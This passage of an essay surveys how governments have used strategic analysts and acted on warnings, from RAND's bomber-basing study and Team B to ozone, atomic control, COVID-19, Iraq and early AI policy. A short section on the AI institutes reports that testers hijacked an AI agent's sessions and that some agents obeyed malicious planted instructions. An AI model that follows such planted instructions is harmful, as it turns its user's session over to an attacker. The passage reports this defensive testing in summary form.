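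The measures would have cost only about 5% of planned spending on SAC and its defence. Suppose a budget pays for 1,000 bombers, of which 20% would survive an attack. Spending 5% of the budget on protection leaves 950 bombers, and more bombers survive in total if protection raises the survival rate above about 21% (200 / 950). The same report criticised the habit of answering every new Soviet weapon with a crash programme to build a similar one. It argued that matching the Soviets plane for plane would matter little if most of the American planes would be destroyed on the ground.

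The base study does well on the five questions. The analysts clarified the aim (bombers that could still strike after an attack), compared real alternatives, submitted to outside review and changed their advice when missiles appeared. The study is also the strongest evidence that analytic institutions are useful, but it became famous partly for that reason, which calls for caution.

### Systems analysis in McNamara's Pentagon

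Robert McNamara brought the method into the government when he became defence secretary in 1961. Hitch moved from RAND to the Pentagon to run its budget, and young analysts nicknamed the "whiz kids" came with him or followed. William Kaufmann, who arrived from RAND as a consultant in 1961, was among the first civilian strategists to gain real influence over Pentagon decisions, according to Li (2016). McNamara's staff grouped weapons by purpose instead of giving each service a share of the money and letting it choose its own weapons. Air Force missiles and Navy submarines therefore had to compete as ways of deterring the same attack.

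One of the successes of analysis was a study of how to limit the damage from a nuclear war, although it came from a rival office. Glenn Kent's memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, recounts how Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research director, asked Kent, then an Air Force brigadier general, to compare everything that might reduce American losses, from missile defences and fighter planes to fallout shelters and attacks on Soviet launchers. The work took most of a year, and his main conclusion was that offensive weapons dominated the balance between the two countries.

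That conclusion is more credible because it came from an Air Force officer, who had little professional reason to reach it about defences his service might have helped to run. McNamara used the same logic in 1967 to argue against a large missile defence. The analysis did not settle the matter at the time, but it gave opponents of missile defence the argument behind the 1972 treaty.

The TFX, later called the F-111, was the failure. In 1961 the Air Force wanted a plane that could fly fast at low altitude to bomb distant targets, and the Navy wanted one that could circle for hours above its ships and shoot down attackers. McNamara told them to share one design, which his staff expected to save about $1 billion. In 1962 he overruled the military evaluators, who preferred Boeing's proposal, and chose General Dynamics's, whose two versions shared more parts.

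The saving depended on one airframe being able to do both jobs. A plane strong enough for supersonic flight near the ground is heavy, but a plane for an aircraft carrier has to be light. The Navy's version grew too heavy for comfortable use on carriers, and Congress stopped paying for it in 1968 after General Dynamics had built seven. The Air Force's version had a troubled start but served for decades. The estimated saving was not absurd as arithmetic, but it was a mistake to treat the technical question as settled and then overrule the people who knew most about it.

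Wohlstetter's group had avoided this error by using the same bomber throughout and changing only how the Air Force used it. If their assumptions about cost were somewhat wrong, the Air Force could adjust its refuelling stops. McNamara, by contrast, had to commit to a design years before anyone could fly it.

### Clever people with the same false belief

Daniel Ellsberg spent the summer of 1958 at RAND and joined the staff the next year. In his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, he describes colleagues as clever as any he had met, who worked at all hours and talked about little but work at lunch. He worked 70-hour weeks. He and Alain Enthoven, another young economist, did not join RAND's generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect.

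Nearly everyone at RAND was working on how to stop a Soviet surprise attack from destroying American bombers, a problem that the supposed missile gap made seem desperately urgent. Ellsberg writes that they believed they understood the danger better than the generals, Congress or even the president. Then the 1961 intelligence estimate showed how few missiles the Soviets had. He concluded that this invalidated nearly all the secret studies he had read or worked on, and undermined their basic premise that Moscow was seeking world conquest as Hitler had.

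RAND analysts often argued with each other. At his first meeting, Ellsberg offered an opinion and the strategist Herman Kahn told him, "You're absolutely wrong," which delighted Ellsberg. But the analysts seldom questioned whether the Soviet threat was real, and argued mostly about what followed from it. Secrecy made this worse, because outsiders who could have challenged the premise were not allowed to read the studies.

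A shared premise can make several studies wrong at once. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong for separate reasons. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000. If all five also rest on one premise that has a 50% chance of being false, that chance rises to at least 50%, however carefully the analysts check one another's calculations.

The 1956 report already relied on the premise. It said it had assumed fewer Soviet weapons than the intelligence agencies did, and noted that past estimates had tended to be too low. That was true of the first Soviet atomic bomb, but in 1956 the agencies were predicting hundreds of bombers that the Soviets never built, so the report's lower figures may still have been too high. The report also gave a reasonable argument for not relying on Soviet caution. It pointed out that in November 1941 American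 staff officers had thought an attack too risky for Japan, while Japanese planners were debating whether the odds at Pearl Harbor were 60 to 40 for or against. Most of the planners thought the odds were against them, but they went ahead anyway.

Ellsberg wrote as a lifelong opponent of nuclear weapons who regretted his earlier work, so he may overstate how much of RAND's analysis was invalidated when the missile gap turned out to be false. Studies that used the gap to justify more American missiles lost their basis. But protecting bombers was still a good idea in 1961, because shelters and warning systems do not threaten anyone much and would have been useful against a smaller Soviet force too.

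### JASON, the Office of Technology Assessment, Team B and Net Assessment

Other American institutions differed from RAND in whom they served and how easily their clients could get rid of them.

JASON is a group of academic scientists, at first mostly physicists, who have studied technical problems for the government each summer since 1960. They choose their own members and keep their university jobs, so their livelihoods don't depend on pleasing a client. In 1966 they told McNamara that bombing North Vietnam had not measurably reduced its ability to support the war in the South, and proposed a barrier of electronic sensors to detect people and trucks moving south. McNamara built a version of the barrier at great expense, but it did not stop the traffic. The government did not follow the advice to stop the bombing, which continued for two more years.

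JASON had more success in 1995, when the Clinton administration was deciding what kind of nuclear test ban to seek. Some officials wanted to permit explosions equal to several hundred tons of TNT to check that old warheads still worked. A JASON panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell, which included weapons designers, reported that the United States did not need such tests to stay confident in its weapons. President Clinton announced that August that he would seek a ban on explosions of any size. The directors of the weapons laboratories also gave him assurances, so JASON was not the only cause, but its report removed the main technical argument for the weaker ban. JASON's judgment on AI looks worse in hindsight. In a 2017 report for the Pentagon, its members thought that AGI attracted attention out of proportion to the size of the field and its success up to then.

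Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it, and gave control of the office to a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. The office's reports usually set out options instead of recommending one. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Carter concluded that a near-perfect shield was too remote a prospect to serve as a basis for national policy. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the paper, but the office asked outside reviewers to check it and then refused. Congress kept funding SDI, though it regularly gave Reagan less than he asked for.

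The new Republican majority closed the office in 1995 to save about $22 million a year. This looks like a bad trade. The office would have paid for itself if it had a 5% chance each year of preventing one $440 million mistake, which is a small mistake by the standards of weapons programmes. But the savings from preventing mistakes would have been invisible and spread across many committees, while closing the office gave the majority a cut it could point to immediately.

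In 1974 Wohlstetter published articles accusing the intelligence agencies, with some justification, of underestimating Soviet missile deployments year after year in the 1960s. In 1976 the CIA director, George H. W. Bush, approved Team B, a one-off exercise in which outside panels examined the same secret evidence as the agency's analysts. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the best-known panel, which studied Soviet aims, and nearly all its members were already pessimistic about them.

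Competing analysis can expose a premise that analysts share, but this panel's members shared a different premise of their own. When they found no evidence that the Soviets could track American submarines without listening for them, they suggested that the Soviets might have deployed such a system secretly, so a lack of evidence could not count against the threat. They also expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, roughly twice the true number. The agencies' next estimate was more pessimistic than earlier ones, and several panel members used the exercise to campaign against arms control. Adding a second panel, made up of optimists or even of people who had not made up their minds, would have made the exercise a better test.

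The Office of Net Assessment compared American forces with those of rivals over the long term, including the weaknesses of both. Andrew Marshall, who joined RAND in 1949, ran the office from 1973 to 2015. He and James Schlesinger, another RAND analyst and later defence secretary, distrusted models that treated the Soviet Union as a single calculating agent. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), their reading in anthropology and management helped Schlesinger explain why the Soviets kept spending heavily on air defences that were becoming obsolete.

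Marshall used an organisational model to argue that the US should keep some bombers. If Soviet generals would spend heavily to stop bombers whatever the threat, keeping some was a cheap way to make Moscow waste money. His influence is hard to measure because few people could read his office's assessments and the Pentagon had other reasons to want bombers.

In March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered Marshall's office closed, told the Pentagon to reassign its staff, and asked for a plan to rebuild it in line with his priorities. Senator Charles Grassley, who had long complained that the office paid for research with little bearing on its task, welcomed the decision. The order kept net assessment as a task for the department, but it did not guarantee that whoever took it on would be as free to tell a secretary that a rival was doing better or worse than he thought.

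### Soviet scientists and Star Wars

Advisers can also influence a closed government. After Reagan announced SDI in March 1983, a group of Soviet scientists, including the physicists Yevgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, studied how Moscow should respond. They concluded that it should not build its own shield, because decoys, faster-burning rockets and weapons to disable satellites could defeat the American system at a small fraction of its cost. They knew the arguments well, partly because they had been discussing them with American physicists who opposed missile defence at home.

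The scientists did not stop every Soviet attempt to match SDI. Designers in the arms industry had been working on space weapons before Reagan's speech, and they used SDI to ask for more money. In May 1987 they launched a huge spacecraft intended as a step towards an orbiting laser, but it failed to reach orbit. Mikhail Gorbachev, however, talked publicly of a cheaper, "asymmetric" response and never approved a Soviet shield on the American scale.

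Gorbachev also changed his negotiating position. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he refused any deal that did not confine SDI to the laboratory. In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, argued that SDI would never work well enough to justify holding up disarmament. Two weeks later Gorbachev agreed to treat medium-range missiles separately, and that December he and Reagan signed a treaty banning them.

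The timing suggests that the scientists' advice influenced Gorbachev, but he badly needed to cut military spending and would have been looking for a reason to give way. The advice was probably right, and it also gave him a technical argument for avoiding an expensive race, which he could use against his own generals and might have struggled to produce alone.

### The AI institutes

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff test whether advanced models can help people make biological or chemical weapons or break into computer systems, whether the models can act on their own for long periods, and whether users can get round the safeguards. The United States created a counterpart within the Commerce Department and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The two institutes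 jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in late 2024.

The institutes' access rested on voluntary agreements with the companies, a weaker position than RAND's in the 1950s. The Air Force gave RAND its war plans and could act on RAND's advice by moving its own bombers. The institutes had to ask companies for information and then advise governments that did not control the product.

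The clearest effect of their early work was on companies. In 2025 the American centre found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a computer for its user. Its testers combined these flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, and could then take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. The British institute sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI changed some of those protections. These improvements concerned how to make a product safer, not whether to build or release it.

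An American evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025, was used more politically. The centre found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents using American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The administration already favoured American models, so the results, though they may be sound, do not show that testing changed its policy.

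Officials seem to want technical help. For *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures on behalf of OpenAI, and none was confident of predicting AI's effects or knowing the best course. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said that decision-makers hear both that AI will end humanity and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Another expert thought that leaders had enough information but did not believe it in their gut, and needed to use the technology themselves. Pruet and colleagues conclude that AI companies should supply better information, as nuclear scientists did in the Cold War. That is sensible, but a company that sells AI is not a neutral judge of what governments need to know, and the comparison is imperfect because the government paid most of the nuclear scientists.

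### RAND on AGI

RAND has returned to this kind of question in a collection on the AGI race, commissioned with Perry World House, and in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025). Mazarr and Agachi set out six possible national strategies for AI, including AGI and superintelligence. They argue that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 deals mainly with short- and medium-term steps, and that few people are working on a strategy for the wider change. They recommend starting with some "no-regret" steps.

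A no-regret step is worth taking whichever forecast proves right. Wohlstetter's refuelling bases came close to being one, because they worked against both a small and a large Soviet bomber force. But he could count bombers and measure distances, and he knew what an atomic bomb did to a parked aircraft. Nobody can yet estimate the cost and effect of superintelligence in the same way, so RAND can compare strategies for it but cannot calculate which is best nearly as confidently.

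RAND has also influenced policy more directly. *Politico* reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had helped shape President Biden's October executive order on AI, including its requirement that companies report on their most powerful models. The article raised concerns about RAND's independence, since Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about catastrophic risks from AI, had given it more than $15 million that year. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Air Force kept its refuelling bases when presidents changed, but influence that depends on one administration's sympathy can end when that administration leaves office.

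### Why governments listen

If governments listen because analysts have better answers, they should sometimes abandon plans they liked. The base study and the 1995 test ban fit this fairly well, as does a 1954 RAND report by Bruno Augenstein. He had access to secret data suggesting that hydrogen bombs would be lighter and more powerful than expected. Hounshell recounts that Augenstein realised this would make intercontinental missiles worth building even if they missed their targets by a wide margin. His report helped persuade an official committee to recommend building them. In these cases the question was narrow, the client had the power to act, and the analysts had worked out something the client did not know.

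Governments may also use analysts as cover for what they already want to do. In *A Litany of Horrors*, Johnson reviews a history of RAND that accuses it of promoting the Air Force's interests and prolonging the Cold War by 30 years, and he wants historians to be even more critical. The 30-year figure is hard to believe, because many other people on both sides wanted large forces. RAND also gave the Air Force unwelcome advice, warning that its bombers would be destroyed on the ground. But it said nothing about whether the Air Force needed so many bombers, and in 1956 it explicitly declined to judge. The use of analysts as cover explains Team B much better than it explains RAND, and it also explains part of Gorbachev's interest in his scientists.

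Analysts may also matter because they give officials a common language. The base study spread the idea that a deterrent consists of the weapons that would survive an attack, not all the weapons a country owns. *Analysis for Military Decisions* (Quade 1964) collects lectures that RAND gave to users of analysis rather than its producers, and it includes the base study as a case history. The lectures also covered the method's weaknesses and possible abuses. Once officers, budget staff and members of Congress thought in terms of survivable forces, they could argue about Polaris or missile defence without first agreeing on politics. American and Soviet scientists could do the same, which made the 1972 treaty easier to negotiate.

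A shared language can also spread mistakes. According to the National Security Archive's summary of her work, the scholar Lynn Eden found that American planners measured the effects of nuclear weapons by blast and left out the enormous fires they would start. Most officials therefore underestimated how destructive the weapons were, and the United States built more of them than its own aims required. The blast formula used to compare hydrogen and fission bombs also leaves out fire. Blast was easier to calculate, and eventually everyone who used the planners' figures repeated the error without thinking about it.

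For big choices, analysis seems to have mattered most by giving officials a common language. Analysts rarely stopped a weapon that a president and a service both wanted, but they often changed what officials compared, and this affected decisions years later. RAND's *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* claims only that analysis is useful if it finds a better system than the one a government would otherwise have accepted. The AI institutes are still building their own common language, a set of tests for dangerous abilities that companies and governments both take seriously. The choice of tests will also determine which dangers officials overlook, because a minister who asks whether a model has passed is unlikely to ask about an ability that nobody has tried to measure.

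## Whether governments act on warnings of unfamiliar dangers

Analysts can warn a government about a danger that nobody has experienced, but acting early costs money and annoys people, and the danger may never arrive. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Muehlhauser then headed, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick how well policy-makers had handled dangers that resembled the arrival of AGI. If they had usually done well, people outside government would have less reason to work on AGI's risks themselves.

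### The MIRI study

MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* lists six features of AGI that a past case should largely share to be informative.

1. AGI may become a major threat at a somewhat unpredictable time.
2. The world may have very little experience with it by then.
3. A good outcome may require solving a difficult problem of global coordination.
4. Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
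5. Policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem.
6. A bad outcome would be a global disaster, and a good one would benefit people everywhere.

Sinick found that most of his cases were poor matches. Climate change will mainly hurt poor people in poor countries, so policy-makers have less to fear from it personally. Solar storms, which can damage satellites and power grids, are too small a danger. Even the highest damage estimate he found, $30 billion a year, comes to $1.5 trillion over 50 years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans about $13 trillion. Eradicating smallpox took impressive global cooperation, but people had known the disease for thousands of years, and rich countries stood to save money. In 1968, the United States was spending about $100 million a year on routine smallpox vaccination.

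The financial crisis was the closest match of these. Sinick concluded that the poor decisions behind it were a small but significant reason to doubt that policy-makers will deal successfully with AI risk. He also looked briefly at cyberwarfare, the Cuban missile crisis and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

MIRI called the work on the financial crisis shallow and the work on those last three cases very shallow. Sinick drew his view of the crisis from one book, by the economist Alan Blinder, and his notes on ozone from the first 100 pages of another. MIRI said it could not yet draw any confident conclusions.

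The fifth criterion is also less simple than it looks, because an incentive works only on people who believe in the danger. Sinick pointed out that people who think the risk from AI is large may act to save their own lives, while those who think it is small may assume that any harm will fall on others.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases of low toxicity that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The warning was theoretical. Scientists did not expect noticeable ozone losses until the middle of the 21st century (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021, *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*).

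Some governments acted on the theory anyway. The United States, Canada and a few Nordic countries banned CFCs in most spray cans. Spray cans had accounted for about 58% of CFC sales in 1976. The North American bans were fully in place by 1978, but most other countries did not follow, and growth in other uses of CFCs offset the reduction.

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which provided a framework for later talks but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. According to Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning*, ozone there was 60% below earlier levels for part of the year. In September 1987, 26 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which called for a 50% cut in CFCs by 1999. They later agreed to ban CFCs completely by 1996.

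A theoretical warning about CFCs was enough for a few countries to take a cheap measure, but a worldwide treaty took something more alarming. *Sherwood Rowland* (Brooks, 2012) concludes from the 13-year delay between the warning and the Montreal Protocol that it takes a disaster to spur action. The discovery of the ozone hole surely helped, since governments agreed the first international limits 28 months after it. But the United States and Canada had banned most CFC spray cans before anyone had measured any damage, and scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole when diplomats signed the protocol.

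The cost fell mainly on chemical companies and the businesses that used CFCs. It turned out to be so small that, according to Willi and colleagues, few consumers noticed the change. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on alternatives made it easier for governments to act. The treaty also sped up that progress. In January 1988, after a year of research anticipating the protocol, Bell Laboratories and AT&T announced a cleaning fluid that could replace half of all use of one CFC within a year.

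Governments could have done more in 1975 with technology they already had. Willi and colleagues calculate that replacing CFCs from then on would have made the ozone hole smaller and its recovery earlier. They do not call the delay unreasonable, because many scientists still doubted the theory and nobody could estimate the cost of replacing CFCs without knowing what would replace them.

### International control of atomic energy

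The physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and warned both that the atomic bomb would lead to an arms race. He wanted them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating international control. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years.

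According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 made radical ideas respectable. In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that a United Nations authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The United States would hand over its bombs in the last stage. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that none of them would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

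President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto, and a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step, so the Americans would have learned a great deal before giving up anything. Five days after Baruch presented his plan in June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union proposed that all countries destroy theirs within three months of a treaty. Ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan that December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

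American policy-making was muddled. Baruch staffed his team with friends who knew little about atomic matters. He also campaigned publicly against the veto, although it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could threaten war whatever the Security Council decided. Many officials thought a Soviet bomb was far off, but a rough comparison should have worried them. Soviet GDP in 1946 was about 14 times the total cost of the Manhattan Project, so the Soviet Union could have paid for a project of that size over four years with less than 2% of its output a year.

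But Zaidi and Dafoe think better policy-making would probably not have produced a treaty, because the strategic obstacles were severe. They think these obstacles also made policy-making more muddled and weakened support for control on both sides. Any plan had to proceed in stages, and each stage would have left one side exposed. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to bomb the Soviet Union. Stalin had committed to building a bomb and did not seem to fear an arms race.

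Some American leaders did change their minds. In 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, wanted political concessions in return for atomic information, and by July 1945 he wanted to force the Soviet Union to liberalise first. That September, about to retire, he urged a direct agreement with Moscow. Others moved the opposite way in 1946, after quarrels over Iran and Turkey and a spy scandal. By 1947 even Oppenheimer, who had led the consultants who drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, wanted the United States to withdraw from the talks.

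### The financial crisis of 2008

In 1998 Brooksley Born, who headed the US futures regulator, warned about derivatives that banks traded privately with each other. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower defaults. Born proposed a public inquiry into whether this market needed rules. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the securities regulator opposed her, partly because they feared that the inquiry itself would cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts. In 2000 Congress exempted most of the market from regulation.

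Ten years after her warning, the insurer AIG nearly collapsed because it had used such contracts to insure mortgage investments and could not pay what it owed. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Even then, the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue on 29 September. Share prices fell by about 7% that day, and the House passed an amended version on 3 October. Wider rules for banks and derivatives followed in July 2010.

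Acting early would have cost banks and traders the most. The crisis mostly hurt people who lost homes and jobs, while some of the financiers most involved had already collected large bonuses.

Born's warning looks more complete in hindsight than it was. MIRI reports that Blinder gives seven main causes of the crisis, including the rise in house prices, heavy borrowing, dishonest or careless mortgage lending, and poor work by credit rating agencies. Rules for derivatives would have dealt with only some of these. But Born had asked for an inquiry, and her opponents could have allowed one without accepting her conclusions. Sinick blames overconfidence and neglect of unlikely disasters, and adds that some of the risks were no agency's responsibility.

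### COVID-19

Governments had plenty of general warning of a pandemic. A British exercise in October 2016 showed that the country could not cope with a severe flu outbreak. In September 2019 a board set up by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. The United States had still not fully replaced the masks it took from its emergency stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic.

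On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China noticed a statement on the Wuhan health commission's website about a cluster of pneumonia cases. Chinese authorities gave the WHO information only on 3 January, after it asked. In early January, Wuhan police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for telling colleagues about the disease. The government closed off the city on 23 January. Most Western governments waited until March, when Italian hospitals were overflowing and researchers at Imperial College London estimated that an unchecked epidemic could kill about 500,000 people in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. South Korea moved faster. It had suffered an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in 2015, and then changed its rules so that laboratories could get new tests approved quickly.

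The vaccine programmes went much better. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain gave the first dose of a fully tested vaccine outside a trial on 8 December. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, supported six vaccines and paid for doses before trials had shown which ones worked. If each vaccine had an independent 40% chance of success, backing one would leave a 60% chance of having nothing, while backing six would reduce that to about 5% (0.6⁶). The chances weren't fully independent, because all six vaccines targeted the same protein, but the reasoning was sound. Russia took a bigger risk by approving its vaccine in August 2020, before large trials had begun.

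This success also depended on preparation. American government scientists had studied the key protein in related coronaviruses for years, and companies had been developing the new kind of vaccine that Pfizer and Moderna used. Governments had paid for much of this research but neglected masks, testing and plans for closing schools. Taxpayers paid for the vaccines, while weak preparation harmed people who lost work, schooling or their lives. The WHO estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, including indirect deaths.

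### Iraq in 2003

A shock can also make a government act against the wrong target. On 6 August 2001 President George W. Bush received an intelligence warning that Osama bin Laden was determined to strike inside the United States. Within a month of the 11 September attacks, the United States invaded Afghanistan, where bin Laden was based. In March 2003 it invaded Iraq, which had not taken part in the attacks.

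Bush had campaigned for a humble foreign policy. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) describes how September 11 reversed his administration's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. Officials learned nothing new about Iraq from the attacks, but they became much more afraid of what terrorists might do with biological or nuclear weapons. Some of them had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein since the 1990s, and they could now present this as protection against a worse attack.

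UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles of banned weapons by March. Suppose an official started out 90% sure that Iraq had such stockpiles, and thought inspectors had a 40% chance of missing them if they existed. Finding nothing should have lowered his estimate to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 1} \approx 78\%$$

A second round of equally good inspections that also found nothing would have lowered it to 59%. Inspections cost very little compared with a war, so there was a strong case for continuing them. France, Germany, Russia and China wanted to, though some also had commercial or political reasons. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

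The officials who chose the war bore little of its cost. That fell on Iraqis, on the soldiers who fought there and on taxpayers.

### The cost of acting

One explanation for these differences is that governments act when acting costs them little. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) compares the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement to limit greenhouse gases, and argues that the United States acted on its own costs and benefits both times. It expected to gain enough from protecting the ozone layer to justify complying even if no other country did. For Kyoto, influential studies found that the United States would lose overall even if every country complied.

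Suppose a cut in pollution brings a country benefits worth 5 and the rest of the world benefits worth 20. If the cut costs 2, the country should make it alone. If it costs 10, the country needs a treaty in which others make cuts too. If it costs 30, the cut isn't worth making even for the world as a whole. Sunstein thinks Montreal was like the first case for the United States, and he doubts that Kyoto was clearly worth its cost even for the world as a whole.

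In *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, a reply to a newspaper article in which Sunstein made a similar argument, Grundmann (2012) denies that cost-benefit analysis was decisive. Officials in the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and the State Department pushed for the treaty despite long resistance from the White House. American CFC makers already faced restrictions at home and wanted their European competitors to face them too. The European Community dropped its opposition after Greens entered the German parliament.

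Both accounts could be largely right. Low costs don't produce a treaty by themselves, but they make it easier for its supporters to win, and Grundmann agrees that replacing CFCs proved much easier than the industry had claimed. Britain is a harder case for Sunstein. Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, note that Britain was much more reluctant than the United States to limit CFCs but actively supported limits on greenhouse gases. Its costs and benefits may have differed, but an explanation based on cost needs evidence that they did. Daniel Magraw, responding to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, also objected that the comparison plays down important differences between the two problems.

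### Personal danger

Another explanation is that leaders act when they are in danger themselves. The table sets both explanations against what governments did.

| Decision | Cost of acting, as leaders saw it | Were leaders themselves at risk? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting CFCs | Low | Hardly | Acted after 13 years |
| Kyoto Protocol (United States) | High | Hardly | Refused |
| Control of atomic energy | Very high | Yes | Failed to agree |
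| Regulating derivatives | High for banks | Mostly in reputation | Refused until the crisis |
| Preparing for a pandemic | Low | Partly | Did little |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Low compared with lockdowns | Partly | Acted within months |
| Invading Iraq | Far lower than the real cost | They thought so | Acted on a false belief |

Cost explains governments' responses better than personal danger to their leaders does. It fits every row except pandemic preparation, though it fits Iraq only because officials badly underestimated what the war would cost. Personal danger fits poorly. An atomic war would have killed leaders in Washington and Moscow, and they still did not agree. Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, was in intensive care with COVID-19 two weeks after he ordered a lockdown, but the risk to his own health had not made him act early. Governments succeeded in protecting the ozone layer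 even though most of the expected harm lay far in the future. President Reagan had a skin cancer removed in 1985, but he was 74, so future ozone loss was little threat to him.

Neither explanation accounts for the failure to prepare for pandemics, since preparation was cheap and would have protected leaders too. Suppose a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any year and would cost $10 trillion. Preparation that prevented just 5% of the damage would be worth $10 billion a year. But a leader who expects five years in office has only about a 10% chance of facing a pandemic (1 − 0.98⁵). About nine times out of ten, he would pay for the preparation and only a successor could benefit. Short horizons also affected atomic policy. Zaidi and Dafoe find that most American policy-makers looked no more than about a decade ahead.

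A shock makes leaders willing to spend heavily, because the danger has arrived and voters are watching. They tend to spend the money on ideas that somebody has already worked out. In 2020 these included years of vaccine research, and in 2001 they included a plan to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

### How closely the cases resemble AGI

The next table scores the five main cases on MIRI's criteria, with 2 for a close match, 1 for a partial match and 0 for a poor one. The Iraq scores are for the danger officials said they feared, terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. All the scores are rough judgements. Those for the financial crisis follow Sinick's comments, though he could not tell how much advance work that case required.

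| | Ozone | Atomic control | 2008 crisis | COVID-19 | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable timing | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Little experience | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard global coordination | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Much work in advance | 1 | 2 | ? | 2 | 1 |
| Personal incentives | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Global stakes | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total out of 12 | 7 | 12 | 6–8 | 10 | 8 |

These scores look discouraging, but the criteria behind them are coarse. Governments did best on ozone, which has one of the lowest scores, and failed completely on atomic control, which has a perfect score even though Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences between nuclear technology and AI. Private companies are developing AI, and it is harder to check what a rival is doing with it. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which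 more stops being useful. These differences would probably make AI harder to control. But Zaidi and Dafoe also thought the great powers of 2021 knew more about each other than those of 1946 did, and had less directly opposed interests.

The failure of 1946 is also weak evidence about how well governments reason. If there were as many obstacles as Zaidi and Dafoe believe, careful governments might have failed 80% of the time and careless ones 95% of the time. Failure would then be only about 1.2 times as likely with careless governments as with careful ones. Born's case is stronger evidence about their judgement, because an inquiry did not need any foreign government's consent.

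The five cases suggest that large actions tend to follow visible harm. The biggest government responses came after Hiroshima, the ozone hole, the fall of Lehman Brothers, the crowded hospitals in Italy and the September 11 attacks. However, visible harm is part of what made these cases famous, so some of the pattern may be a selection effect. MIRI's list of cases for further study included genetic engineering and asteroids, where scientists raised the alarm before any disaster.

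## How governments have acted on advanced AI since 2022

Nobody can yet judge decisions on advanced AI by their results, because the technology is still changing quickly. That leaves less room for hindsight bias. But most of the estimates and minutes a historian would want are still secret, so the answers to the five questions are rougher here than for the missile gap.

Critics of AI policy often call a government irrational when they disagree with its goals. An official who wants to slow down the Chinese armed forces and one who wants Chinese companies to keep buying American chips can both reason well and recommend opposite rules. The argument that a rule would fail to achieve its makers' own goals is a different objection, and it can be right whatever the goals should be.

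### American chip export controls

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted sales to China of the chips used to train large AI models and of the equipment for making those chips. BIS said it wanted to stop China from using advanced computing for military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had described the broader aim of keeping as large a lead as possible in such technologies.

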